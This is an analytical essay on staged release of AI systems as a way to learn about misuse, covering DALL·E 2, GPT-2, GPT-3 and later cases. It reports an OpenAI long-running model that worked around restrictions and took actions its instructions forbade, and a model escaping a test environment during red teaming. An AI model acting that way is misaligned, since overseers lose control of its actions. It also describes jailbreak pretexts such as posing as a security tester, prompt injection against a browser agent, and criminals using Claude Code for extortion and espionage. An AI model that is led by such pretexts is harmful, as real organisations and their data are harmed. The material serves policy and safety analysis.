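# Releasing AI systems in stages to learn about misuse

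## What does it mean to release an AI system in stages in order to learn about misuse?

A developer that releases an AI system in stages gives it first to a small number of users, studies what they do with it, and then lets in more. OpenAI did this with the text generator GPT-2 in 2019, and other developers have since adopted the practice. One reason they give is that some people will try to do harm with a new system in ways that nobody at the company foresaw, and the company would rather discover those ways among a few thousand users than among a hundred million. The practice now extends to some of the most capable systems. In September 2026, Google limited its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, to a restricted group for the time being, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

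OpenAI took DALL·E 2, which turns written descriptions into images, through all the stages of release between April and September 2022. It started with about 200 artists, researchers and other trusted users. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported that they had made more than 3 million images by 18 May. Fewer than 0.05% of the images that users downloaded or shared publicly were flagged as possible breaches of OpenAI's content policy. Human reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, and OpenAI closed the accounts responsible. That works out at no more than about 15 confirmed breaches per 100,000 such images. The count excludes breaches that the filters and reviewers missed. Ordinary use might have produced a higher rate, because OpenAI had asked these users not to share photorealistic images with faces.

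OpenAI then admitted up to 1,000 people a week from a waiting list. During the preview it also began to reject uploads of realistic faces and attempts to depict public figures, and it adjusted its filters and monitoring. In July it opened the system to a million people from the list, each with a monthly allowance of images, as Tech Brew (2022) reported. In September it dropped the list. By then more than 1.5 million people were making over 2 million images a day, and OpenAI wrote in *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022) that safety improvements drawn from real use had made this last step possible.

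### Misuse and the measures against it

*Misuse* occurs when a person uses an AI system to cause harm or break the law, for example by writing phishing emails. The term excludes harm that a system causes against its user's wishes, such as when an AI agent deletes its user's files after the user told it not to. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* makes much the same distinction between "human misuse" and "misaligned AI".

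A *safeguard* is any measure that hinders misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring accounts, or banning users. A *classifier* is a safeguard that works as a separate automated filter. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, added new classifiers to its model Fable 5 in 2026. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the company's description of them as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse and prevent the main model from responding.

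A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a system that gets past its safeguards, such as presenting a request for malicious code as a scene in a novel. A universal jailbreak works for a whole class of harmful requests. The person who finds one may not intend harm, but *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) points out that once it is shared, novices who do intend harm can use it, and the risk rises sharply. According to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers with ten attempts got past safeguards about half the time. Newer models resist better, but developers still have reason to keep monitoring for misuse after release.

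*Pre-release testing* covers all tests of what a system can do and how it behaves before outside users get it. *Red teaming* is the adversarial part, in which testers try to make the system do harm in order to find its weaknesses. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes how, before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company had people inside and outside it hunt for jailbreaks and retried the ones from earlier rounds. Such tests can stop a release without any help from users. Later that month, OpenAI halted the roll-out of another model that had fallen short in safety tests, which experts discuss in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*.

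### What a developer can widen

A *hosted model* runs on the developer's own servers, as the models behind ChatGPT do, so the developer can monitor and restrict its use or withdraw the model. A developer releases a model with *open weights* by publishing its numerical parameters, as Stability AI did with the image generator Stable Diffusion, and anyone can then run or alter the model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting spread of risk as irreversible and the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove.

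Several other arrangements lie between these. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) lists six levels: fully closed, staged release, hosted access, access for other companies' software, downloadable weights, and fully open. A plan to move along this scale can fail. Solaiman describes how Stability AI began with a hosted version of Stable Diffusion and meant to publish the weights afterwards, but they leaked 12 days later.

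*General release* is when anyone who signs up can use the system. DALL·E 2 reached this stage in September 2022. Before general release, a developer can restrict the system in at least seven ways, and most releases combine several.

A staged release can start with a smaller model, as when OpenAI published four sizes of GPT-2 over nine months, ending with the largest. It can also limit the number of users, as with DALL·E 2, or admit only certain kinds of user. A *trusted-access programme* gives a system to selected or identity-checked users, often with fewer restrictions than the public gets. In April 2026 Anthropic was limiting access to Claude Mythos Preview, which can find unknown security flaws by itself, to partners in a scheme called Project Glasswing, and OpenAI was preparing GPT-5.5-Cyber, which seemed likely to go first to vetted organisations (Business Today, 2026).

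Developers can also limit what a system may be used for. According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, GPT-6 Astra would review code for security at launch but would not write exploits, the programs that take advantage of a flaw. Members of OpenAI's Daybreak programme were to be allowed more later. Rate limits cap how much any one person can do. DALL·E 2 users got 50 credits at first and 15 a month after that, each good for three or four images, and could buy more. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) lists reviews of each customer's intended use, quotas and rate limits among the controls on its GPT-3 text models. Access can also depend on region. Even after OpenAI ended the GPT-3 waiting list, it accepted sign-ups only from supported countries.

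Finally, a developer can wait until its safeguards are stronger. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 but made no model of that class public until June, when it released Fable 5 because it had more confidence in its guardrails.

OpenAI combined these limits when it launched Astra. It first released the model to a limited set of organisations in the Daybreak programme, and paying customers and outside developers were due to get access within days (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities* that only a small group of testers would have the model's full hacking ability, even after the broad release. OpenAI also trained the model to refuse a wider range of requests from users it had flagged as high-risk.

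Each limit affects both how much harm users can do and what the developer can learn. A monthly allowance of images limits how many a spammer can make, but it also prevents the developer from seeing what the spammer would have done without it. The developer is also unlikely to learn much about fraud from a bank that tests its own software under a trusted-access programme.

### Staged release and iterative deployment

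Writers often conflate *staged release* with *iterative deployment*. In a staged release, a developer makes one system, or larger versions of it, available in steps, with time between steps to study the effects. In iterative deployment, a developer releases a series of systems and uses what it learns from each to make the next one safer. OpenAI added to the confusion when it described how it opened up access to DALL·E 2, a clear case of staged release, as "an iterative deployment approach".

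A company can use staged release without iterative deployment, or iterative deployment without staged release. It could release every new model to everyone on the first day, study the consequences and use what it learned to build the next one, which would be iterative deployment without stages. It could also widen access to a single product over a year and never make a successor. In 2025, OpenAI published a statement of its safety philosophy that praised iterative deployment. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*, noted that the statement did not mention staged deployment. Robert Trager, who co-directs an AI governance institute at Oxford, told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when releases come often and each differs little from the last, and he doubted that OpenAI's future systems would fit that description.

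Staged release assumes that developers can learn about the behaviour of many users by observing a few users of the same system, while iterative deployment assumes that experience with one system can teach them about a different and usually stronger one.

### Reasons for going slowly

OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) gives the clearest short statement of the argument that staged release provides evidence about misuse. The company says that research and testing cannot predict all the ways people will abuse its technology, so it releases new systems to "a steadily broadening group of people" and uses what it learns to improve them. It can respond to the misuse it finds because it hosts its most capable models.

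The same page gives a separate reason, that society needs time to adjust to more capable AI. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, puts more weight on this reason, arguing that society has to come to terms with each new level of capability. A slow release could help society adjust even if the developer learned nothing from it, provided that schools, courts and newspapers used the time to prepare.

Defenders may also need a head start, because a model that finds security flaws is useful to attackers too. A developer can therefore give defenders access first. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that OpenAI initially limited Astra to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities. This kind of release succeeds if the businesses fix their software, whether or not OpenAI learns anything new about misuse.

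Some releases are staged for reasons unrelated to learning about misuse. In June 2026 OpenAI restricted the model GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the request of the Trump administration, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). A slow release therefore does not prove that a developer set out to learn, and a release that gave defenders more time may have produced very little evidence about misuse.

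### The argument from evidence

The claim that a developer should release a system in steps because the early steps reveal misuse depends on six premises.

1. Testing beforehand misses important misuse. Developers have an interest in this premise, since it favours release, but it has support from outside the companies. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) compares AI with medicines, whose side effects and unapproved uses regulators can hardly anticipate because they arise from complex interactions at the point of use. The same paper observes that risks caught before release are cheaper to reduce and allow more thorough remedies, so the premise gives nobody a licence to skip the tests.

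2. A small release reveals that misuse. For this to hold, some of the early users must attempt what later users will attempt, and the developer must recognise it when they do. A company that picks its first users because it trusts them makes the first condition harder to meet.

3. Harm at that stage is small and repairable. When a few selected customers use a hosted model, the developer can update or shut down every copy with little disruption, as *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) explains. The paper says only that the resulting harms "may be more limited". One user who does something irreversible is enough to defeat the premise, and so is a leak of the weights.

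4. The lessons carry over to wider release and to later models. There is some evidence for this from a neighbouring problem. Anthropic ran a pilot of a Claude agent that works inside a web browser because, as the company told SiliconANGLE (2025), internal tests could not reproduce how people really browse. The danger it had in mind was strangers who hide instructions in web pages to hijack the agent, rather than misuse by the agent's own user. Anthropic adds every attack that succeeds to a library from which it trains later models. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that attacks by professional testers succeeded 17.6% of the time against the older model Opus 4.5 and 3.8% of the time against Opus 5, before any further safeguards. The library also draws on automated attacks and red teaming, however, so the figures do not isolate what the company learned from real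 use.

5. The developer will act on bad news. In their report on GPT-2, Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, wrote that examples of misuse in the wild would affect the timing of OpenAI's releases. A delay costs money, and usually nobody outside the company can insist on one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that the leading proposals for staged and restricted access all leave the decision to the developer.

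6. Exposing people in this way is permissible. Early users at least sign up. The people they might defraud or impersonate do not. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told Nolan that OpenAI's approach amounted to "reckless experimenting on the public".

The first five premises concern whether the method works, and the sixth concerns whether it is acceptable for a developer to use it even if it works. The following sections evaluate these premises.

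Staged release also requires rivals to leave enough time to learn, which no developer controls by itself. The *lead time* of a restricted release is the interval before others offer the same capability without the restriction. DALL·E 2 had a short lead time. Midjourney opened a competing image generator to the public in mid-July 2022 and Stable Diffusion followed in August, as VentureBeat noted when OpenAI dropped its waiting list in September. By then, anyone whom OpenAI's new filters turned away could go elsewhere. Solaiman estimates that solid research on the social effects of a release takes weeks or months and sometimes years, while the *International AI Safety Report* put open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones in late 2025.

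## What did the staged release of GPT-2 find out?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. Given an opening sentence or two, GPT-2 could write several coherent paragraphs, though a good sample usually took a few tries. On familiar subjects, such as Brexit, about half the attempts were reasonable. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed the misuse it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and automated spam and phishing. It therefore published only the smallest of four versions and withheld the training data and training code.

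OpenAI had not yet announced a plan to release the rest of GPT-2. It called its decision to withhold the rest an experiment, said it was not sure this was right, and promised to return to the subject in six months. It adopted the term "staged release" only in May, a change that MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's earlier stance.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
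|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | A technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | A large set of sample texts from all four versions |
| August | 774 million | A first report on the release and a standard agreement for sharing models with researchers |
| November | 1.5 billion | A program for detecting GPT-2's output and an updated report |

(OpenAI at first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.)

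Larger versions of GPT-2 tend to write more coherently, so Solaiman and colleagues wanted to use findings from the smaller ones to decide what to do with the larger ones. They also hoped the delay would give researchers time to work on countermeasures and the public time to grow more sceptical of what it read. Meanwhile, OpenAI shared the larger versions privately. Researchers at Cornell studied whether people believed the model's output, a centre at the Middlebury Institute studied its use by extremists, and groups at the University of Oregon and the University of Texas at Austin worked on bias and detection.

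### Studies of the larger models

Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain tested how credible readers found GPT-2's writing. In August, OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reported an early result, in which 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen the samples the readers saw, to imitate how a disinformation team might work. OpenAI wrote that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models.

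The next test, which Kreps and McCain wrote up in October, used samples that nobody had hand-picked. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of three models, all from the first sentence of the same newspaper article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship. For each model, 200 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, each read one story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. On a combined scale from 1 to 10, the 355-million model averaged 6.07, the 774-million model 6.72 and the full model 6.91, but the difference between the two largest was not statistically significant. This time OpenAI wrote that the results made it more inclined to release the full model, because the gain in credibility seemed low.

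The survey supports that conclusion only weakly. Kreps and McCain expected the difference to become significant with more respondents. The full model also received perfect marks from 19 of its 200 readers, against 14 for the 774-million model, and a propagandist who can generate hundreds of stories and keep the best would care more about those than about the average. The survey used only one news item, and the researchers tested the models one after another, so the groups of readers may have differed. OpenAI was also comparing the full model with the 774-million model, which it had already released. The gain over the 355-million model, the largest it had made public before August, was 0.84 points. A developer who compares each model only with the previous one may see only small gains, even when the total gain is large.

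The Middlebury researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2 by fine-tuning it, which means training a finished model further on a chosen collection of texts. They used writings from four ideological positions: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. They then prompted each model with "The greatest danger facing the world today is". The models quickly picked up the vocabulary of the ideology they were trained on, and the text they produced mostly matched it. Sometimes it didn't. For example, the model trained on right-wing extremism produced a few lines attacking Christianity before it returned to attacking Islam.

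The same team ran the texts through a detector built around Grover, another language model. In a small sample, fine-tuning sharply reduced the detector's ability to spot machine-written text. But the detector rarely mistook human writing for a machine's, so the team argued that even a few positive results from one network of accounts would justify suspicion. The experiment showed that someone with the model and a collection of tracts could produce propaganda in quantity, but not that the propaganda would persuade anyone. The team was still planning to ask experts and non-experts whether they could tell it from genuine propaganda.

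OpenAI's own detector identified about 95% of the full model's texts. The company thought this too low for the detector to work alone, and in August it had estimated that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. Suppose, for example, that a machine wrote 100 of the 10,000 posts on a website and that the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. It would flag 95 of the machine's posts and 495 written by people, so people would have written more than four in five of the flagged posts.

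Text from larger models was harder to detect, but detectors trained on it were more reliable. OpenAI gave this as a reason to publish the full model. The argument is somewhat persuasive for fine-tuned versions, which defenders could study only if they had the model itself. It is less so for ordinary output, because OpenAI had published samples from all four model sizes in May.

### What OpenAI saw of public use

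None of these findings required the public to have GPT-2. The Cornell readers saw stories that OpenAI had generated for them, and researchers needed only a copy of the model to study propaganda and detection. The staged release allowed nine months for the studies, but OpenAI could have taken the same nine months before releasing anything.

From public use, OpenAI learned most about the model's benefits. Programmers built a tool that completes code, the company Hugging Face made a writing aid, and others used the model for poetry, games and chatbots. Solaiman and colleagues wrote that this variety gave them confidence that larger versions would bring further benefits.

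OpenAI looked for misuse by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate movements. It found people discussing how to misuse GPT-2, including a few with explicit plans, but no direct misuse. OpenAI attributed this discussion to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by mid-May. The people involved seemed to understand little about machine learning, and OpenAI found no sign in further monitoring that they had the means to carry out an attack. Other people had built and shared tools that connected GPT-2 to Reddit and Discord, where malicious groups also organise, but OpenAI judged the immediate risk minimal. By November it had seen some discussion of spam and phishing, but no code or instructions for either. It concluded that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

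### Copies of the withheld model

OpenAI acknowledged in February that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2. The day after the announcement, *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) estimated that reproducing the model would cost up to about $100,000 and take at least a couple of months.

In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had trained a model the size of the full GPT-2 and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, under the name ConnorJL, that the project had taken about 200 hours of work and €600 to €800, on top of computing time that Google had given him free. Three OpenAI researchers talked with him for an hour without changing his mind. Buck Shlegeris of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies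 risks from AI, then persuaded him not to release the model.

Leahy's model also turned out to be a poor copy of GPT-2. In an *Addendum*, he reported that it scored 109.47 on one test of predicting text, where lower is better, while GPT-2 scored 8.63. He doubted that his model could generate text as well as even the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in February.

By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had published a full-sized model. That month two master's students at Brown University published one. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues explained that the two students had no earlier experience with language models and had adapted the code for Grover. They valued the computing time at about $50,000 and reported results similar to OpenAI's on most of the text collections they tried. They published the model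 because they thought that many others could do the same and that such models were the best available way to counter machine-written text.

OpenAI therefore had a lead of about six months on the full model. It still withheld its own version until November, although it acknowledged that other developers had already released larger models by then. It said it wanted to give developers of more powerful systems a complete example of a staged release. By that point it could no longer claim to be keeping the capability from anyone determined to have it, and Solaiman and colleagues conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy.

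GPT-2's staged release had some influence. Hugging Face and Grover's creators adopted similar approaches in 2019, and Solaiman noted in 2023 that some researchers still recommended staged release.

### The dispute of 2019

Many academic researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger, and some suspected a publicity stunt. Fortune (2025) described this reaction when covering a dispute between OpenAI and its former policy lead, Miles Brundage, over what the release had meant. OpenAI had shown the full model to journalists before the announcement, but Matt Gardner, a researcher in the field, complained that no researchers he knew of had seen it. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* quotes both Gardner and Jack Clark of OpenAI. Clark had written a few days earlier that the company wanted a conversation about how to assess such risks and who should do it.

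The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objected to how OpenAI had withheld the larger models. It said OpenAI had listed general risks without rigorously assessing them, and outsiders without access could not check them. Meanwhile, newspapers were running headlines about a robot apocalypse. The EFF also rejected OpenAI's comparison with "responsible disclosure" in computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it, because there was no such maker to notify about GPT-2 and OpenAI had set no date for publishing the larger models. Some of these complaints became weaker in May, when OpenAI began sharing the larger models with selected researchers and committed to a staged release.

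Critics also feared that other laboratories would stop publishing their work. Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, but that deceptive ones lose most of their power once people know about them. Zhang's example was Photoshop, which anyone can use and which has done little lasting damage because everyone knows that photographs can be faked. Zhang still accepted a short delay if OpenAI committed to a date.

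Zhang also argued in the essay that GPT-2's unselected samples were too incoherent to be useful to a malicious person. However, Zhang had linked to the wrong samples. After Alec Radford, one of the model's creators, pointed this out, Zhang acknowledged that the real ones were much closer in quality to those OpenAI had chosen to show.

Some supporters of the delay did not think GPT-2 was especially dangerous. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the assumption that access to AI is good in itself. Howard ended up undecided. He thought a couple of months' warning was valuable, but the attacker he feared most was a foreign government, which could easily find $100,000 for its own copy, while many of the people who might defend against it could not.

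Leahy still stood by most of his objections when he withheld his copy. He had been persuaded that someone will eventually build a system that really is dangerous, and that by then researchers need to be used to delaying a release without fear of ridicule. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes his reasoning at length. One commenter called his decision purely symbolic, since his model barely worked. That is true, but Leahy's argument would hold even if GPT-2 itself was harmless, so the absence of misuse could not prove him wrong. The absence of misuse does matter to the critics' complaint about needless alarm, because people may be less willing to listen to a developer that has warned of dangers nobody then observed.

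### What the absence of observed misuse could show

Solaiman and colleagues divided the people who might misuse GPT-2 into the unskilled, those who could program well enough to build something like a spam tool, and well-funded groups such as state-sponsored hackers. Monitoring forums could reveal people without much money or skill if they discussed their plans in public. The researchers thought the well-funded groups were the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse the model. These groups were also the hardest to observe, and OpenAI could not devote significant resources to countering them. OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2.

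Because OpenAI had released the weights, people ran the model on their own computers, and the company had no record of what they asked it to write. It also could not count the users, so it could not estimate how much misuse it might have missed. OpenAI had little time to look for misuse, since the 774-million-parameter model had been public for only about three months when the company reported its findings, and its own full model had not yet been public.

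An experiment in October 2019 showed that a large deception could easily escape notice. Between 26 and 30 October, Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used a program to submit 1,001 machine-written comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid scheme, which provides health cover for people on low incomes. Input's *Artificial intelligence machine was able to dupe Medicaid.gov* identifies the text generator as GPT-2. Weiss reported in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* that the machine-written comments made up more than half of all those submitted. According to GCN (2020), the federal website eventually blocked one of the internet addresses he was using, but the others continued undetected. Weiss then withdrew the comments.

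Weiss was a student who meant no harm, and he had no reason to discuss his test on the forums that OpenAI was watching. Someone with worse intentions could have been just as discreet. Weiss described himself to the Harvard Gazette (2020) as "a very novice coder", which weakens OpenAI's inference that people with little technical understanding were unlikely to manage a serious attack. His experiment also exposes a gap in the comparison with Photoshop, because an official may know that machines can write public comments and still be unable to tell which ones to discard.

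OpenAI's monitoring is reasonable evidence that people on those forums did not rush to use the smaller models. It is poor evidence about quiet spammers or governments, and it could not show what people would do later with better models and easier tools. Clark, by then at Anthropic, looked back on the decision in 2024, when training a model of GPT-2's class cost about $20. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes his comparison with financial trading, where someone can be right about what will happen but is unlikely to get the timing right.

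## What has release shown about misuse that testing beforehand had missed?

OpenAI had no record of what people did with GPT-2. It kept the next model, GPT-3, on its own servers, where it could monitor use, and in June 2020 it began letting outside developers and researchers send requests to the model. Its observations are some of the earliest evidence that testing before release misses important misuse, which is the first premise in the argument for staged release.

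### GPT-3 and Codex

OpenAI first released GPT-3 as a private beta with a small group of users. It reviewed what each customer planned to do, capped how much text they could generate, and tested riskier uses with a few customers before deciding whether to allow them more widely. It later offered Codex, a model that writes computer code, through the same service. By March 2022 it had ended the waiting list because it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse.

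OpenAI had written its rules and built its detection systems mainly around the dangers that its own and outside research had pointed to, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. By March 2022 it had stopped hundreds of people or groups trying to misuse GPT-3, and they had a much wider range of purposes than political disinformation. Some were producing spam for dubious medical products, and others were using the model to role-play racist fantasies.

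OpenAI had failed to foresee some of this misuse and had underestimated how common the rest would be. It did not say which cases were which, and the difference matters for the premise of staged release. Automated spam was on the list of dangers that OpenAI published with GPT-2 in February 2019, so nobody needed a release to identify it. But the company could learn only from use how much spam there would be compared with propaganda, because testers can establish that a model will write an advertisement for a fake cure but not how many people will want one.

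Knowing which kinds of misuse are common helps a company decide which safeguards are worth having. In earlier influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion, people wrote long misleading articles by hand. OpenAI expected later operations to use GPT-3 to write such articles, so it limited how much text the model could produce at a time. It then ran a pilot study of longer texts and found that the limits had little effect on how often users broke its rules. It came to believe that short posts, which a length limit doesn't stop anyone from producing in bulk, might be the greater risk because they can amplify misleading content or draw more attention to it.

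The pilot is better evidence against the old limits than for the new theory. OpenAI had worked with a small number of customers on long texts, and propagandists were probably not among them. The pilot could show that the limits did little to prevent ordinary rule-breaking, but it could show little about what a propagandist would do without those limits.

OpenAI also found that academic tests of language models often did not reflect the problems it saw in practice, partly because their prompts were unlike those real users write. It therefore developed its own measures of toxic text, and classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It also used the classifiers to filter the training data. It admitted that it had been slow to deal with some kinds of misuse because it had no clear policy on them.

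OpenAI published these lessons soon after ending the waiting list, so it had probably learned most of them while access was still restricted. This makes GPT-3 a better example of staged release than many later cases. But the company didn't say how many users it had or how many cases of each kind of misuse it had found, so outsiders couldn't tell how common any kind was. The early experience also didn't show that the original fear was mistaken. Influence operations did appear, and OpenAI was still finding them years later, as The Hacker News reported in *OpenAI Bans Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used to Run Influence Operation* (2026).

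### Extortion and fraud with Claude

By 2025 AI models could carry out long tasks on a computer, and some people used them to do far more damage than a spammer. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, a programming tool that can run commands by itself, to break into networks and steal data, and who then threatened to publish it unless the victims paid. The operation may have affected at least 17 organisations in a single month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions.

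The stolen material included medical records, bank details and social security numbers. Claude also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand and wrote the ransom notes, which asked for between $75,000 and $500,000 in Bitcoin, and occasionally more. The criminal had told Claude that the work was authorised security testing.

Anthropic banned the accounts, began developing a classifier for this type of activity, added another detection method and shared technical details with partners. These steps came too late for the organisations whose data the criminal already had. Those organisations had not agreed to try out a new tool, and Claude Code was already on general release.

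Anthropic had identified that operation in June 2025. In mid-September it detected a more ambitious one, which it attributed to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The operators had again posed as security testers. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the campaign and banned accounts as it identified them. It then improved its classifiers for hacking and began work on systems that might spot such attacks earlier. The lessons from June may have helped Anthropic notice the second campaign, but they did not prevent a similar pretext from working.

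A North Korean employment scheme from the same summer as the extortion case is stronger evidence that release can reveal misuse that testing misses. North Korean operatives were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, and their wages were intended to help fund the country's weapons programmes. They seemed unable to do basic technical work without it. By Anthropic's count, 61% of their activity was building web pages and similar interfaces, and another 26% was general programming. Red teams normally check whether a model will produce something harmful, but most of Claude's answers to the operatives were harmless in themselves. The harm came from who was asking and why, so tests of individual requests would have found almost nothing to object to.

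Even so, Anthropic relied on more than watching its users to discover this scheme. It found many of the accounts through public reporting, then more through information that other organisations shared privately. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) notes that the scheme began before language models were widely used and that the FBI had reported on it. Testers who had read the FBI's warnings could have asked how a language model might help with such a scheme.

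### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a full cycle of limited use, failure, pause, repair and renewed use. The case concerned unwanted behaviour by a model rather than misuse by a person, and the users were OpenAI's own staff, a stage before any public release. It is relevant because OpenAI drew the same conclusion from it as from GPT-3, that no fixed set of tests can anticipate everything.

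OpenAI built a model to work by itself for very long periods, and announced that it had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access to the model and monitored what happened. To complete its tasks, the model sometimes worked around restrictions and did things its instructions ruled out. OpenAI paused access because the existing tests had missed these failures.

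OpenAI then turned the incidents into new tests and reported that models that did better on them also behaved more safely in real use. Its models had become worse at retaining their instructions during long sessions, so it trained this one to retain them. The old controls had checked each action separately, so OpenAI added a monitor that reviews a whole session and can pause the work and alert the user. It also made long sessions easier for users to inspect.

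Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than the old ones, and OpenAI judged the actions they missed to be low in severity. It then let a limited number of staff use the model again, and after several weeks it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

OpenAI clearly acted on bad news here, even though this somewhat hindered its own research. The replay is weaker evidence that the repairs will last. OpenAI tested the safeguards on the sort of failures that had prompted it to build them, so the results reveal little about how the safeguards would handle new kinds of failure, and it published no detection rates. One of the two main incidents it described also took place during an internal evaluation, so a test had exposed the problem. Longer tests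 might have exposed it before any employee used the model for ordinary work.

The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, praised the company for pausing and for publishing a candid account, but was not surprised by the failures. Zvi argued that the repairs would catch more of the model's attempts to get around restrictions without removing its motivation to try. On this view, a developer can use limited release to find and fix an underlying problem, but it is "sitting on a time bomb" if it only patches each new symptom.

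### Would better red teaming have found the same things?

All of these accounts come from the developers, and none has a comparison group. To measure what release adds, a developer would have to record what its testers looked for and found, then compare that with the misuse that appeared later. Neither company did this in these reports. Both earn money from releasing models, and both choose which cases to publish. Outsiders can sometimes confirm part of an account. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a Russian espionage operation against more than 20 organisations, and Microsoft had described some of the same methods in July 2026. That supports Anthropic's account of what the attackers did, but it doesn't show whether earlier tests could have predicted it.

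Anthropic never said that its tests had missed the danger of extortion or espionage. It had predicted that the relevant abilities would keep improving, but was struck by how quickly they had done so at scale. Posing as a security tester is also an obvious tactic for a red team to try. Some of the surprises with GPT-3 were also foreseeable, since OpenAI had warned of spam a year before anyone outside the company used that model.

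OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October 2026, also gives direct evidence that more determined testing finds more weaknesses. It describes how the company's strongest models found new ones when set to attack the environments in which it trains and tests new models. Precautions before release may prevent some misuse altogether. Between December 2025 and August 2026, Anthropic found people using its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models for hacking, but nobody using its more capable Fable and Mythos models, which had stronger safeguards against it. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because attackers had less opportunity to try those two models. Fable had been public for less than three months by the end of that period, and Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos.

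Even a large red team is small and unusual compared with the public. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers worked on it over several months. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages, according to the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. OpenAI drew them from a network of trusted experts. Such people can imagine a fraud, but they do not depend on one for their income, so they have less reason to keep at it for weeks. They also cannot lawfully extort money from a real hospital, and they could attack an imitation of its network only if someone had thought of that attack and built the imitation.

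Red teamers also usually test what a model can do, whereas release shows what people choose to do with it. OpenAI's long-running model is a similar case, because it broke its restrictions without being asked to. As Zvi pointed out, Anthropic's Mythos had already escaped from a closed test environment during a red-teaming exercise, but the testers had told it to try. From an exercise like that, OpenAI would have learned that a model might be able to escape, but not how often one would do so during ordinary work.

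The case for release is therefore strongest for learning how often misuse happens and for finding misuse that consists mostly of innocent requests. There is much weaker evidence that release uncovers whole categories of misuse that good testers would never have thought of. A developer could also get some of the benefit of release from a better test. OpenAI wrote such tests as part of its response to the failures of its long-running model, although it needed those failures to know what to put in the tests.

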